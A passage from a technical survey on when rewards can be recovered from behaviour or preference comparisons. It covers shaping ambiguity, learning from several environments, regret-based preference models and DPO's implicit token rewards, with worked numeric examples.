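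In the walker's town, preferring the sparsest reward would lead the observer to the wrong one. The true reward has four nonzero entries, for the path, the lane, the gate and the last stretch from the café. But a reward of −1 for the street and 0 for everything else fits the same walks, and so does a reward of 1 for the path alone. With either, the observer would think that the walker doesn't care about coffee. If the walker became more patient, with γ = 0.9, the lane would be worth 2 + 0.9·8 = 9.2 and the gate 6, so a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 would take the lane 96% of the time. An observer using either sparse reward would still predict 50%.

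Limiting the size of rewards is safer in this respect because it excludes only extreme candidates, but it also achieves less. As the bounds for changed dynamics and discounting showed, it protects against large losses after small changes while still allowing many shaped alternatives.

Simplicity has much the same problem as sparsity, since "dislikes one street" is a very short description of someone. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity concerned an observer who must also infer how the person plans. Fixing the behavioural model excludes most of their empty explanations, but not the myopic reward α log π(a | s), which takes hardly more code than the policy itself.

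### When an assumption gives a probabilistic guarantee

Assuming that the true reward is sparse or simple helps only if the observer also restricts the learning algorithm's output to the same set of candidates. Skalse and Abate point out that their transfer results hold for every true reward, since for each one there is another reward that fits the same behaviour but fails after transfer. That other reward needn't be simple, so without the second restriction the algorithm could still return it.

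Skalse and Abate show how restricting the candidate rewards can replace a worst-case failure with a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose people's rewards follow some probability distribution, and a set of candidates contains a person's true reward with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose also that the algorithm returns a member of this set whenever one fits the data, and that any member it could return orders policies as the true reward does. Then the observer recovers the right policy ordering with probability at least 1 − δ. For the guarantee to transfer to a new environment, these members must also agree with the true reward on the ordering there.

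With δ = 0.05, the observer would be right about at least 95% of people. For the others, the true reward may lie outside the set. The observer gets a warning of this if no candidate fits the person's behaviour, but not if a wrong candidate fits, as the sparse rewards did in the walker's town.

A larger set of candidate rewards is more likely to contain the true one, but also more likely to contain two that fit the same behaviour and disagree after the change. The value of δ is only as reliable as the assumed distribution of rewards, and watching more people doesn't help to estimate that distribution. If a thousand commuters walk to work like this walker, their walks don't show how many want coffee and how many just dislike the street. The observer needs other evidence about what people tend to value.

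Restricting the candidate rewards also does little to correct for a wrong behavioural model. Skalse and Abate prove that a smaller set makes inference more tolerant of such errors only by removing ambiguity or by excluding the rewards for which the error matters. An observer who assumes the one-step planner is optimal will usually infer the wrong reward for it, however carefully they chose the set.

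### Averaging over the rewards that fit

An observer who cannot rule out any candidate reward must still decide how to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three existing approaches. Most methods use one reward that fits, without confirming that it is right. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. A third group minimises the average regret over the rewards that fit, weighted by a prior.

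A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the average of its returns under many reward functions equals its return under the average reward function, called the centroid. The policy with the lowest average regret is therefore the optimal policy for the centroid. The observer can compute the centroid once and then plan as usual.

The set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour is unbounded, so an average over it exists only if the observer bounds the set or gives extreme rewards little weight. A common choice is to give equal weight to all rewards whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior favours some behaviours over others. Suppose someone can stop at once or continue to a second choice between two options, with a discount factor of γ = ½. If we draw the rewards for all four actions at random from that range, continuing is best about 58% of the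 time, because the person can take the better of the two later options. The prior therefore favours continuing even before the observer has seen any behaviour.

Lazzati and Metelli instead construct priors that don't favour any of the policies a demonstrator might show, and derive formulas for the centroids under all three standard behavioural models. This removes the bias they identified, but neutrality between policies is also an assumption about people. Even before watching a pedestrian, we think they are more likely to walk along the pavement than into traffic. A neutral prior leaves out that knowledge, so it is reasonable only if the observer has none.

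Averaging also doesn't have to land near the truth. Suppose we give equal weight to every state-action reward that fits the behaviour of the Boltzmann-rational person who works for money and has all its entries between −10 and 10. This is the common kind of prior, not one of Lazzati and Metelli's, but it makes the arithmetic easy. The potentials average 10 for having money and 9 for not having it, which equal the optimal values. The centroid is therefore the advantage function, which rewards the person's old habits. It is 0 for working, −0.9 for resting, 0 for spending and −1 for waiting.

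Suppose the rules then change so that only people who rest get the money. The person should rest and then make the purchase, which is worth 9 to them. Under the centroid, resting has a reward of −0.9 and no later reward makes up for it, while working has a reward of 0. A planner that used the centroid would have them work forever and never buy anything.

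## Demonstrations from several environments

Restricting the candidate rewards in advance risks excluding the true one. Another approach is to collect more varied evidence. Rewards that fit the same behaviour often predict different behaviour once the dynamics or the discounting change. This makes the new behaviour hard to predict, but watching the demonstrator both before and after the change can help the observer rule out candidates.

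Most of the results below assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, that episodes never end, and that the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy (MCE) model with a known degree of randomness.

### The flat and the cottage

Two people each divide their time between a flat in town and a cottage on the coast. Every day, each person either stays where they are or takes the train to the other place. The discount factor is γ = ½, and their rewards are as follows.

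| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in town | 0 | 0 |
| Set out for the coast | 0 | 2 |
| Stay at the coast | 2 | 0 |
| Go back to town | 2 | −2 |

The first person enjoys every day that starts at the coast. The second doesn't mind where they are, but likes setting out for the coast and dislikes going back to town. Their rewards differ by a shaping term with a potential of 4 at the coast and 0 in town, so they behave alike. With α = 1, both set out for the coast on 73% of the days that start in town and stay at the coast on 73% of the days that start there.

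The outbound line then closes, so anyone who sets out from town ends the day back in town, while trains from the coast still run. Because setting out and staying now both end in town, the choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards. The first person sets out on 50% of days and the second on 88%, so the observer can tell which person is which.

Let p and q be the potentials of the town and the coast while the trains run, and let p' and q' be their potentials during the closure. The table gives the reward changes that the observer can't detect in each case.

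| | Trains running | Outbound line closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in town | −p/2 | −p'/2 |
| Set out for the coast | q/2 − p | −p'/2 |
| Stay at the coast | −q/2 | −q'/2 |
| Go back to town | p/2 − q | p'/2 − q' |

A change is undetectable in both environments only if the two columns agree. The first row requires p' = p, the second then requires q = p, and the third requires q' = q. Every entry is then −p/2, so the only undetectable change adds the same number to every reward.

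A reward here is a point in four-dimensional space, and the undetectable changes in each environment form a plane through the origin. The two planes meet in a line, which consists of the constant changes. With more states, the planes become subspaces with one dimension per state. Only changes that lie in every subspace remain undetectable across all the environments, and these always include the constant changes.

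Watching the person at two discount factors can work just as well. If the trains run normally but γ rises from ½ to 0.9, the rows for staying give p' = 5p and q' = 5q. The row for setting out then gives q = p, so again only a constant is left undetermined.

### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues gave a general condition in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Every reward that fits the behaviour π₁ in the first environment comes from some guess V₁ at the values of the states, and the same is true in the second environment. If the reward is the same in both, then for every state and action

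α log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = α log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')]

Because the policies are known, these equations are linear in the unknown values. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if a reward change can be a shaping term in both only when its potential is constant in at least one. With two such environments, the observer either recovers the reward up to an additive constant or finds that no reward fits both policies.

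Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. They write the coefficients of the equations as a matrix, with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each state in each environment. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, its number of independent columns, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In the train example, the matrix has four columns and rank 3. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35.

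Some ambiguities remain however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can't recover the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. Suppose we add 5 to every reward on sunny days. No action affects how many sunny days there will be, so no choice changes. An observer can therefore learn that someone prefers swimming to reading on sunny days, but not whether they are happier on sunny days than on others.

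An observer who can't fully recover the reward can still sometimes plan correctly in a new environment. If watching the demonstrator in a third environment wouldn't narrow down the reward any further, every reward that fits the first two environments also gives the right policy in the third. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent around. After watching four demonstrators act under different wind patterns, the observer still couldn't recover the reward but could plan correctly for other wind patterns. The guarantee wouldn't cover a grid with a machine that let the agent choose the wind.

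### Letting the observer choose the task

Amin and Singh (2016) had earlier let the observer design the experiments in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by picking a sequence of environments and seeing an optimal policy for the same unknown reward in each. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a known task reward to the person's own. In their example, the task reward covers parking a car, and the driver's own reward covers courtesy to others.

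The identification method is a binary search. In each state, the person can either stay for good or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. If their reward for a state lies between −1 and 1 and they stay, it must be at least 0. The observer then adds a task reward of −0.5, and if the person still stays, their own reward must be at least 0.5. Each demonstration halves the remaining interval, so ten of them determine the reward to within 0.001. The observer can do this for all states at once, because each demonstration includes the person's choice in every state.

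The known task reward sets the scale of the person's reward, which optimal behaviour alone does not determine. The method assumes that the person's reward depends only on the state and that the person never makes mistakes.

Often the observer can't choose the tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues have the machine propose a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the proposal is worse than what they would have done by more than a tolerance ε. If d numbers describe the reward, the number of demonstrations grows at most in proportion to d² log(d/ε), whatever the tasks are. The machine may never learn the full reward, but it eventually stops proposing policies that fall short by more than ε.

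### Environments that are too similar

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the condition guarantees little when the observer must estimate them from data.

Suppose the outbound train fails on only 1% of days. The rank is still 3, so in principle the observer can tell the two people apart. But the first person now sets out on 73.0% of days and the second on 73.2%, so the observer would need about half a million choices made in town to be reasonably sure which is which.

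Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more extreme example, with two states and a demonstrator who wants to be in one of them. In the first environment, actions don't affect where the demonstrator goes next. In the second, one action has a very small effect. The demonstrator acts almost at random in both, so the exact negative of the true reward fits the demonstrations almost perfectly, even though the rank condition holds. In a third environment, where actions matter, relying on that negative reward loses about 4.8 out of a maximum possible reward of 10.

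One proposal is to measure the angle between the two environments' subspaces of undetectable reward changes. With limited data, demonstrations from each environment only narrow the true reward to a band around that environment's subspace. The overlap between the two bands is small if they cross at a wide angle, but if they are nearly parallel, it is long and thin and contains rewards far from the true one.

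Both subspaces contain the constants, so the smallest of the angles between them, known as principal angles, is always zero. The one that matters is the second, θ. If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss from using that reward under any dynamics is at most

ε̂ / (C · sin²(θ/2))

where C is a constant that depends on the problem. In the train example, θ is about 19° when the line closes completely and 0.14° when 1% of trains fail. For the same ε̂ and C, the guarantee is about 19,000 times weaker in the second case.

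Even at wide angles, the guarantee is more useful for comparing environments than for predicting losses. For an MCE demonstrator with α = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, a single factor in the bound is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that such constants tend to be large, but their experiments support the importance of the angle. They inferred a reward from one demonstrator in a north wind and another in an east wind, then tested it in a south wind and in a windless grid where the effects of the actions had been swapped around. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the rewards transferred better.

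Errors in the estimated dynamics cause a related problem, because a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed a threshold proportional to the estimation error. The singular value is close to zero when the equations are nearly redundant. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

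### Choosing which environment to watch next

Collecting demonstrations is often harder than changing the environment. A robotics lab can easily alter the weight of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin and colleagues ask which of a fixed set of dynamics the observer should choose next.

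Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each set of dynamics, they measure how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond to a small change in the weights in each direction. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate the reward in directions with a strong response, but no number is enough in directions with no response. These include shaping terms and changes to the rewards of unreachable states. The remaining directions form what the researchers call the identifiable subspace of those dynamics.

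The method has two phases.

1. In the warm-up phase, the observer watches the demonstrator under each of the available dynamics in turn. How informative an environment is depends on the unknown reward, so the observer needs a rough estimate before choosing.
2. In the selection phase, the observer compares, in every direction, the information that an environment would add with the information already collected. The largest of these ratios is the environment's information gain, and the observer chooses the environment with the highest gain.

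Suppose the observer has collected 50 units of information in one direction and 0.5 in another. An environment that adds 1 unit in the first direction has a gain of 0.02, and one that adds 1 unit in the second has a gain of 2. The observer picks the second environment, whose gain then drops to 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

The gain also limits the loss in transfer. After the warm-up, the loss under any of the available dynamics is at most the gain of those dynamics multiplied by a measure of the remaining statistical error. If the observer collects m demonstrations in each of n rounds, the bound on the worst loss shrinks in proportion to 1/(nm), apart from logarithmic factors. This result assumes that the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and that m is not too large.

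The number of available environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. If only one of 100 environments is informative, an observer who keeps cycling through all of them wastes most of the demonstrations.

For dynamics outside the available set, the bound has a second term that only a better set of environments, not more data, can reduce. This term covers directions that matter under the new dynamics but that none of the available ones reveal. For example, if the trains run normally in every available environment, no number of demonstrations will show what the person would do during a closure.

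Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The observer could choose from ten sets of dynamics and saw 100 demonstrations in all. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments. The ten sets differed from one another by about the same amount in the first column and by uneven amounts in the second.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
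|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments differed from one another by similar amounts, observing demonstrations in several of them helped much more than choosing carefully which ones to use. The choice mattered more when some environments were nearly redundant. The last two rows show that a reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than copying the behaviour seen there.

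The largest saving came in a set of 100 random mazes, each with three goals of unknown value. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. But the guarantee covers the version with a warm-up, which caught up only after about 60. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up, which took a third of the demonstrations, was too cautious.

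The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. A demonstrator who wanders at random through such a maze shows that the ordinary squares are worth the same, which is harder to see when the demonstrator can reach a goal.

### Carrying a reward into a known target environment

Sometimes the observer has demonstrations from only one environment but knows where the reward will be used and has data on the dynamics there. The usual approach is to estimate the reward and then plan with it, so any error in the estimate passes directly into the plan. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) instead solves the equations for both environments together.

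They set this up as a minimax problem. One set of functions represents candidate values for the two environments, and another is used to find where those candidates violate the Bellman equations. Solving the problem jointly adjusts the estimate for the first environment to what matters in the second. Small errors in solving the first environment's equations then have no first-order effect on the second. Roughly, halving such an error halves its effect in the two-step method but quarters it in the joint one. Errors from limited transition data remain in both methods. Tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

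This makes better use of the data but does not reduce the ambiguity. Hao and colleagues choose one reward from those that fit by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy. A standard choice makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. For the first person in the train example, this gives ½ each for setting out and staying at the coast, and −½ each for the other two actions. This reward fits the person's behavior perfectly while the trains run, but it predicts that they will set out on 73% of days during the closure, although they actually do so on 50%.

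### Do people meet the assumptions?

The reward must be the same in every environment the observer sees, but two people in different cities may want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose surroundings change over time. A constant reward is more plausible in that case, though people's values can change too. Amin and colleagues allow the reward to differ between tasks, but only by an amount the observer knows.

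With more than one environment, the observer can partly check the assumptions. In the train example, the reward has three unknown numbers, apart from the constant, and must fit four frequencies.

Suppose the closure distracts the second person, so that α rises from 1 to 2. They set out on 73% of days instead of 88%. An observer who still assumes α = 1 infers rewards of 1 for setting out and for staying at the coast, and 0 for the other actions. From these rewards, the observer predicts that the person will stay at the coast on 73% of days during the closure. But they stay on only 56%, so the observer can tell that something is wrong.

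The check fails for someone who doesn't adapt. If the first person hasn't heard about the closure, or sets out from habit, they still set out on 73% of days and stay at the coast on 73%. The observer infers the same reward as before, with 1 for setting out and 1 for staying at the coast, and this time all four frequencies match exactly. The rank condition also holds, so the observer appears to have recovered a unique reward, but that reward is wrong.

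The myopic reward α log π(a | s) makes all states equally valuable under any dynamics, so it always explains the behavior of a person who acts the same way in every environment. Demonstrations from several environments therefore help only if the person notices how the environments differ and adjusts their behavior. An observer could wait until the person has had time to adjust, but would have to judge how long that takes.

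Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect demonstrators, including those whose randomness the observer has misjudged. The bounds gain an extra error term proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. This term is small for someone who is nearly optimal, but more demonstrations don't remove it. For a strongly biased person, such as the planner who looks only one step ahead, it could be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

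### Rewards that depend on where the person ends up

The second person in the train example likes setting out for the coast, even if the train never gets there. It seems more natural to like arriving, as a third person does. This person gets a reward of 2 for arriving at the coast from town, −2 for arriving back in town from the coast, and 0 for everything else, including a failed attempt to leave town.

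During the closure, this person sets out on 50% of days, just like the first person. Their reward, defined over full transitions, is a shaped version of the first person's, so the two behave alike under every timetable. An observer who assumes state-action rewards will conclude that this person enjoys being at the coast, and no further change to the trains will correct this mistake.

Cao and colleagues point out that when a reward depends on the next state as well as the current state and action, an observer in a fixed environment loses nothing by averaging it over next states. But the average changes with the dynamics, so a person whose reward over full transitions is fixed can seem to have a different state-action reward in another environment. The results about two environments assume that the state-action reward is the same in both.

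Changing the discount factor can separate the first and third people, because the shaping cancels only at γ = ½. With γ = 0.9 and the trains running, the first person sets out from town on 86% of days and the third on 55%. But changing the discount factor doesn't remove successor-state redistribution. Removing it requires different transition probabilities. If an action has k possible outcomes, the observer needs to see it under at least k different sets of probabilities to determine the reward for each outcome. On the slippery grid, each move can end in three places, so the observer needs at least three environments.

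## Rewards inferred from human comparisons

An observer can show a person two examples of behaviour and ask which is better, instead of watching what the person does. Much of the training of language models relies on such comparisons. Comparisons can remove the shaping ambiguity completely, but only if people compare the right things and judge them in the way the observer assumes.

### Whole walks and parts of walks

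The usual model assumes that people judge a trajectory fragment ζ, which is any run of consecutive steps, by its return G(ζ), and that they make more mistakes when two returns are close:

P(ζ₁ preferred to ζ₂) = exp(βG(ζ₁)) / (exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂)))

Shaping adds γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start) to the return of an n-step fragment. The first term vanishes over a whole episode but remains if the fragment stops before the episode ends.

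Suppose the walker compares two one-step fragments, the path from home to the park and the street from home to the café. Their rewards are 2 and 0, so with β = 1 the walker prefers the path 88% of the time. A walker with the reward shaped by V∗, who mildly dislikes one street and cares about nothing else, gets rewards of 0 and −1 and prefers the path 73% of the time. Both fragments start at home, so Φ(home) cancels, and the difference between the two walkers' answers comes from ½(Φ(park) − Φ(café)). Comparing whole walks would not have distinguished them, because the walk by the park and the lane beats the walk along the street by 1 under both rewards, so both walkers prefer it 73% of the time.

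Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains undetermined after unlimited comparisons of several kinds.

| Theorem | What the observer learns | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | The exact return of every episode | Shaping with zero potential at every starting state; unreachable transitions |
| 3.8 | Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Impossible transitions only |
| 3.9 | Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; unreachable transitions |
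| 3.10 | Error-free comparisons of all fragments | Scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order and signs of the rewards |
| 3.11 | Error-free comparisons of whole episodes | At least scale, unreachable transitions and the shaping in 3.9 |
| 3.12 | Preferences between gambles over whole episodes | Scale, unreachable transitions and the shaping in 3.9 |

The condition on starting states is needed because shaping lowers each episode's return by the potential of its starting state. If some walks started in the park, comparing them with walks from home would reveal the difference between the park's potential and home's, but would still leave the café's potential undetermined.

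Theorem 3.8 is so strong partly because it allows a comparison with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens. The walker prefers entering the park to nothing 88% of the time if the reward for entering is 2, and 50% of the time if it is 0. The frequency of this preference therefore determines the size of a single reward, which no demonstration can reveal. But the comparison is hard for people to make, because they would have to judge a moment in the park without thinking about where it leads.

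Comparisons of whole episodes also rule out successor-state redistribution, because each episode shows which next state occurred. During the roadworks, the walker who doesn't mind diversions values an open street at 4 and a diversion at 3, and prefers the open street 73% of the time. The walker who is delighted by an open street and furious about diversions values them at 10 and −3, and almost always prefers the open street. So a reward learned over full transitions from comparisons of whole episodes can transfer to new dynamics if every transition possible there was reachable before, but it still can't safely transfer to a new discount factor.

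### Why the mistakes matter

In these theorems, noisy answers reveal more than perfect ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why with an example. A person can choose a safe option that gives 0, or a risky one with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the win exceeds 10. But someone who never makes mistakes ranks the win above the safe result, and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is 11 or 9, so their comparisons of outcomes can't show whether they should take the risk.

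With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, the person wrongly prefers the safe result to the win about 17 times in a million if the win is 11, and 123 times in a million if it is 9. An observer with unlimited data could tell these apart. Suppose instead that the person presses the wrong button once in every hundred comparisons, however much is at stake. An observer who still assumes Boltzmann noise will infer that the win and the loss are equally large, because the person errs equally often when comparing each with the safe result. The observer will then conclude that the risk is worth as much as playing safe, whether the win is 11 or 9.

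With Theorem 3.12, the observer can learn about reward sizes without relying on mistakes, by asking the person to choose between the safe result and the gamble itself. The person accepts the gamble if the win is worth 11 to them and refuses it if the win is worth 9. This works only if people judge gambles by their expected return.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge a fragment by the rewards inside it. In one of their examples, every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One fragment shows the agent taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent, but most people would surely prefer the first.

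They propose that people judge fragments by regret, meaning how far the decisions in them fall short of the best ones:

regret(ζ) = −Σ A∗(sₜ, aₜ)

The probability formula stays the same, with negative regret in place of the return. In the example, the steps towards the goal have a regret of 0 and the steps away have a regret of 4, so the model predicts that people prefer the first fragment 98% of the time.

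What comparisons can reveal about shaping therefore depends on whether people judge by reward or by regret. Suppose the person who works for money and then buys something is asked to compare a step of working with a step of resting. If they judge by reward, they answer as a one-step planner would act, so their answer distinguishes the payday story from the shop story. If they judge by regret, they prefer working 71% of the time under either story, which is as often as they would choose to work when acting.

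Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is "identifiable", by which they mean that unlimited comparisons determine the set of optimal policies, not necessarily the reward. Under this model, comparisons of single steps reveal the advantage function, so they determine the reward only up to the same shaping and redistribution as demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person.

People might also judge decisions by their outcomes, and Knox and colleagues suggest a version of regret for this case that doesn't correct for luck. The observer would then learn R(s, a, s') + γV∗(s') − V∗(s), which is the true reward shaped over full transitions. The observer still couldn't separate the potential from the true reward, but the learned reward would give the right optimal policies under new dynamics. The corrected version gives only the advantage function, which can give the wrong policies when the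 dynamics change. Whether the learned reward works under new dynamics can therefore depend on whether people judge the purchase of a winning lottery ticket by the win or by the decision to buy it.

### The delivery experiment

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each step cost 1 or 2 dollars, depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short fragments of play. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

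Log loss measures how well each model predicted the answers. Random guessing scores 0.69, the return model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to prefer the fragment that improved the vehicle's position more, which the return model can't explain. But a loss of 0.57 is still fairly close to guessing, partly because an answer of "no preference" can never score below 0.69.

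The regret model also needed less data to learn a useful reward. With between about 18 and 91 comparisons, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the return model did. With 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the return model. Without that batch, the return model did worse than driving at random.

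This is reasonable evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a fragment, at least in a game with an obvious destination. It is weaker evidence about human values, because the participants had learned the reward function from the researchers and were judging by it.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but the observer assumes they judge by return, the observer's algorithm learns an approximation of the advantage function and treats it as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examined how much harm this does.

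Using the exact advantage function as the reward does no harm while the dynamics stay the same, because that function is a shaped version of the true reward. The discount factor doesn't matter either, since no plan can earn more than 0 and the best action earns 0 at every step. In tests, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from an approximation of the advantage function than from the true reward.

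The trouble comes from errors in the approximation, one of which arises even with unlimited data. If all the fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every step changes no comparison. In the money example, spending has an advantage of 0 and waiting has one of −1. Suppose the algorithm learns every advantage plus 2. A person who has the money would then seem to earn 2 by spending it, but 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 by waiting forever. A planner that treats these numbers as rewards and maximises their discounted sum never buys anything. A planner that takes the action with the highest number in each state works for the money and then spends it, as it should.

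Knox and colleagues therefore recommend including steps with a reward of 0 after an episode ends. Like the empty fragment in Theorem 3.8, these steps tie the numbers to a known zero. In their experiments, this moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

They then compared planning with the learned function against taking its best action at each step, in 1,080 runs on small grids, and the results differed in only 75. They predicted which method would do better by looking for loops, meaning routes that return to where they started. If some loop has a positive total, a planner without discounting will go round it forever, and if all loops have negative totals, it will head for an ending. Either bias is harmless when it matches what the task requires. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both methods were close to optimal. So mistaking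 advantage for reward usually did little harm, but the designer could not know in advance which bias the errors would produce.

### Token rewards in language models

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of one) at a time. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. In the older approach, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips that step and adjusts the language model's probabilities to fit the comparisons.

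Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that DPO nevertheless learns a reward for every token, and that this reward is shaped. They treat text generation as an MDP in which the state is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. An episode starts with the prompt and ends with the token that closes the response, and rewards are not discounted.

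DPO assumes a policy π that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before this training. With α for the weight on the penalty, the Bellman equation for this objective gives

α log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s') − V(s)

The right side is the reward shaped with V as the potential. Summed over a whole response, it equals the total reward minus V(prompt). V(prompt) is the same for any two responses to the same prompt, so the comparison probabilities are the same as under r. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the comparison model has an equivalent of this form. DPO can therefore fit any such preferences, but the comparisons don't determine how the person's own reward is spread across the tokens.

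For example, someone asks whether a mushroom is safe, and the model can reply with a warning that starts with "No" or an invitation to eat it that starts with "Yes". The reference model gives each response half the time. A person values the warning at 3 and the invitation at 0, and what they value in the warning might be the plain "No" at the start or the explanation at the end. In either case, with α = 1, DPO's token rewards are 0.64 for "No", −2.36 for "Yes" and 0 for every later token. The nonzero rewards fall on the first token because that is where the model chooses between the responses, so we can't tell from them which words the person cared about.

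Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and inserted two errors, a salary of $250,000 and a management position. The token rewards of a DPO-trained model picked out both. That is useful for finding mistakes, and it is what an advantage function should do. But this is a single example, and the researchers call for larger studies.

Because both responses in a comparison share a prompt, the comparisons also leave an unknown constant for each prompt. This is a weaker result than Theorem 3.9, which assumes comparisons across starting states. The constant doesn't affect the choice between responses to one prompt. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) relies on this when it uses the change in one model's probabilities during training as a reward for training another.

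In a conversation, though, each reply influences the next prompt, so a model that added up its scores over several turns could steer towards prompts with high constants. Developers have usually avoided this by scoring each reply on its own, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0, as Knox and colleagues point out. They prefer to interpret the scores as advantages, which already include the later effects of a reply. A clarifying question could then score well because of the answer it makes possible, even if users don't enjoy being asked. The two interpretations coincide for a single complete response, because regret and return give the same comparison probabilities when both episodes start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) bases its training method on this equivalence.

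### Tools and conversation partners

Appending a token has one possible result, but a web search or a question to a user can have many. The formula then contains the average of V(s') over the possible results, so the terms no longer cancel along a particular transcript.

Suppose a search finds a useful page half the time. The final answer is worth 4 with the page and 0 without it, and the model has no further choices to make. A person comparing a transcript where the search found the page with one where it didn't prefers the first 98% of the time. The model chose the same search in both, so its token rewards are identical and predict that each transcript will be preferred 50% of the time. If the developer trains on this pair, changing the probability of searching can't make the prediction match the person's preference.

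*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives the missing term and notes that its version of DPO is valid only when transitions are deterministic. This condition holds for a calculator, which returns the same result for the same input, but not for a human user. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) changes the penalty so that the unknown constant is the same at every step, but the constants don't cancel when the transcripts differ in length, so the method has to correct for length.

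The transfer problem arises again if the tool changes after training. A token reward learned with a search engine that usually finds the right page includes the value of searching with that engine. In theory, the reward will still favour searching after a worse engine replaces the original.

### Do the learned rewards generalise?

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested how well DPO's implicit reward ranks responses it wasn't trained on, compared with separately trained reward models. The two were about equally accurate on familiar kinds of data. On unfamiliar data, the separate models did better in over 90% of experiments, although the average gap in accuracy was only 3% and the largest was 7%.

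In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined why implicit reward models perform worse than explicit ones. They trained both types from the same language models, with the same data and loss function. The explicit type computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit type uses the probabilities of the tokens.

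In one test, explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer a few responses that agreed with a statement over a few that disagreed. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, far worse than guessing. The implicit models probably failed because raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of another with the same meaning.

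In more realistic tests, with six language models trained on general chat data, the implicit type was not always worse.

| Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

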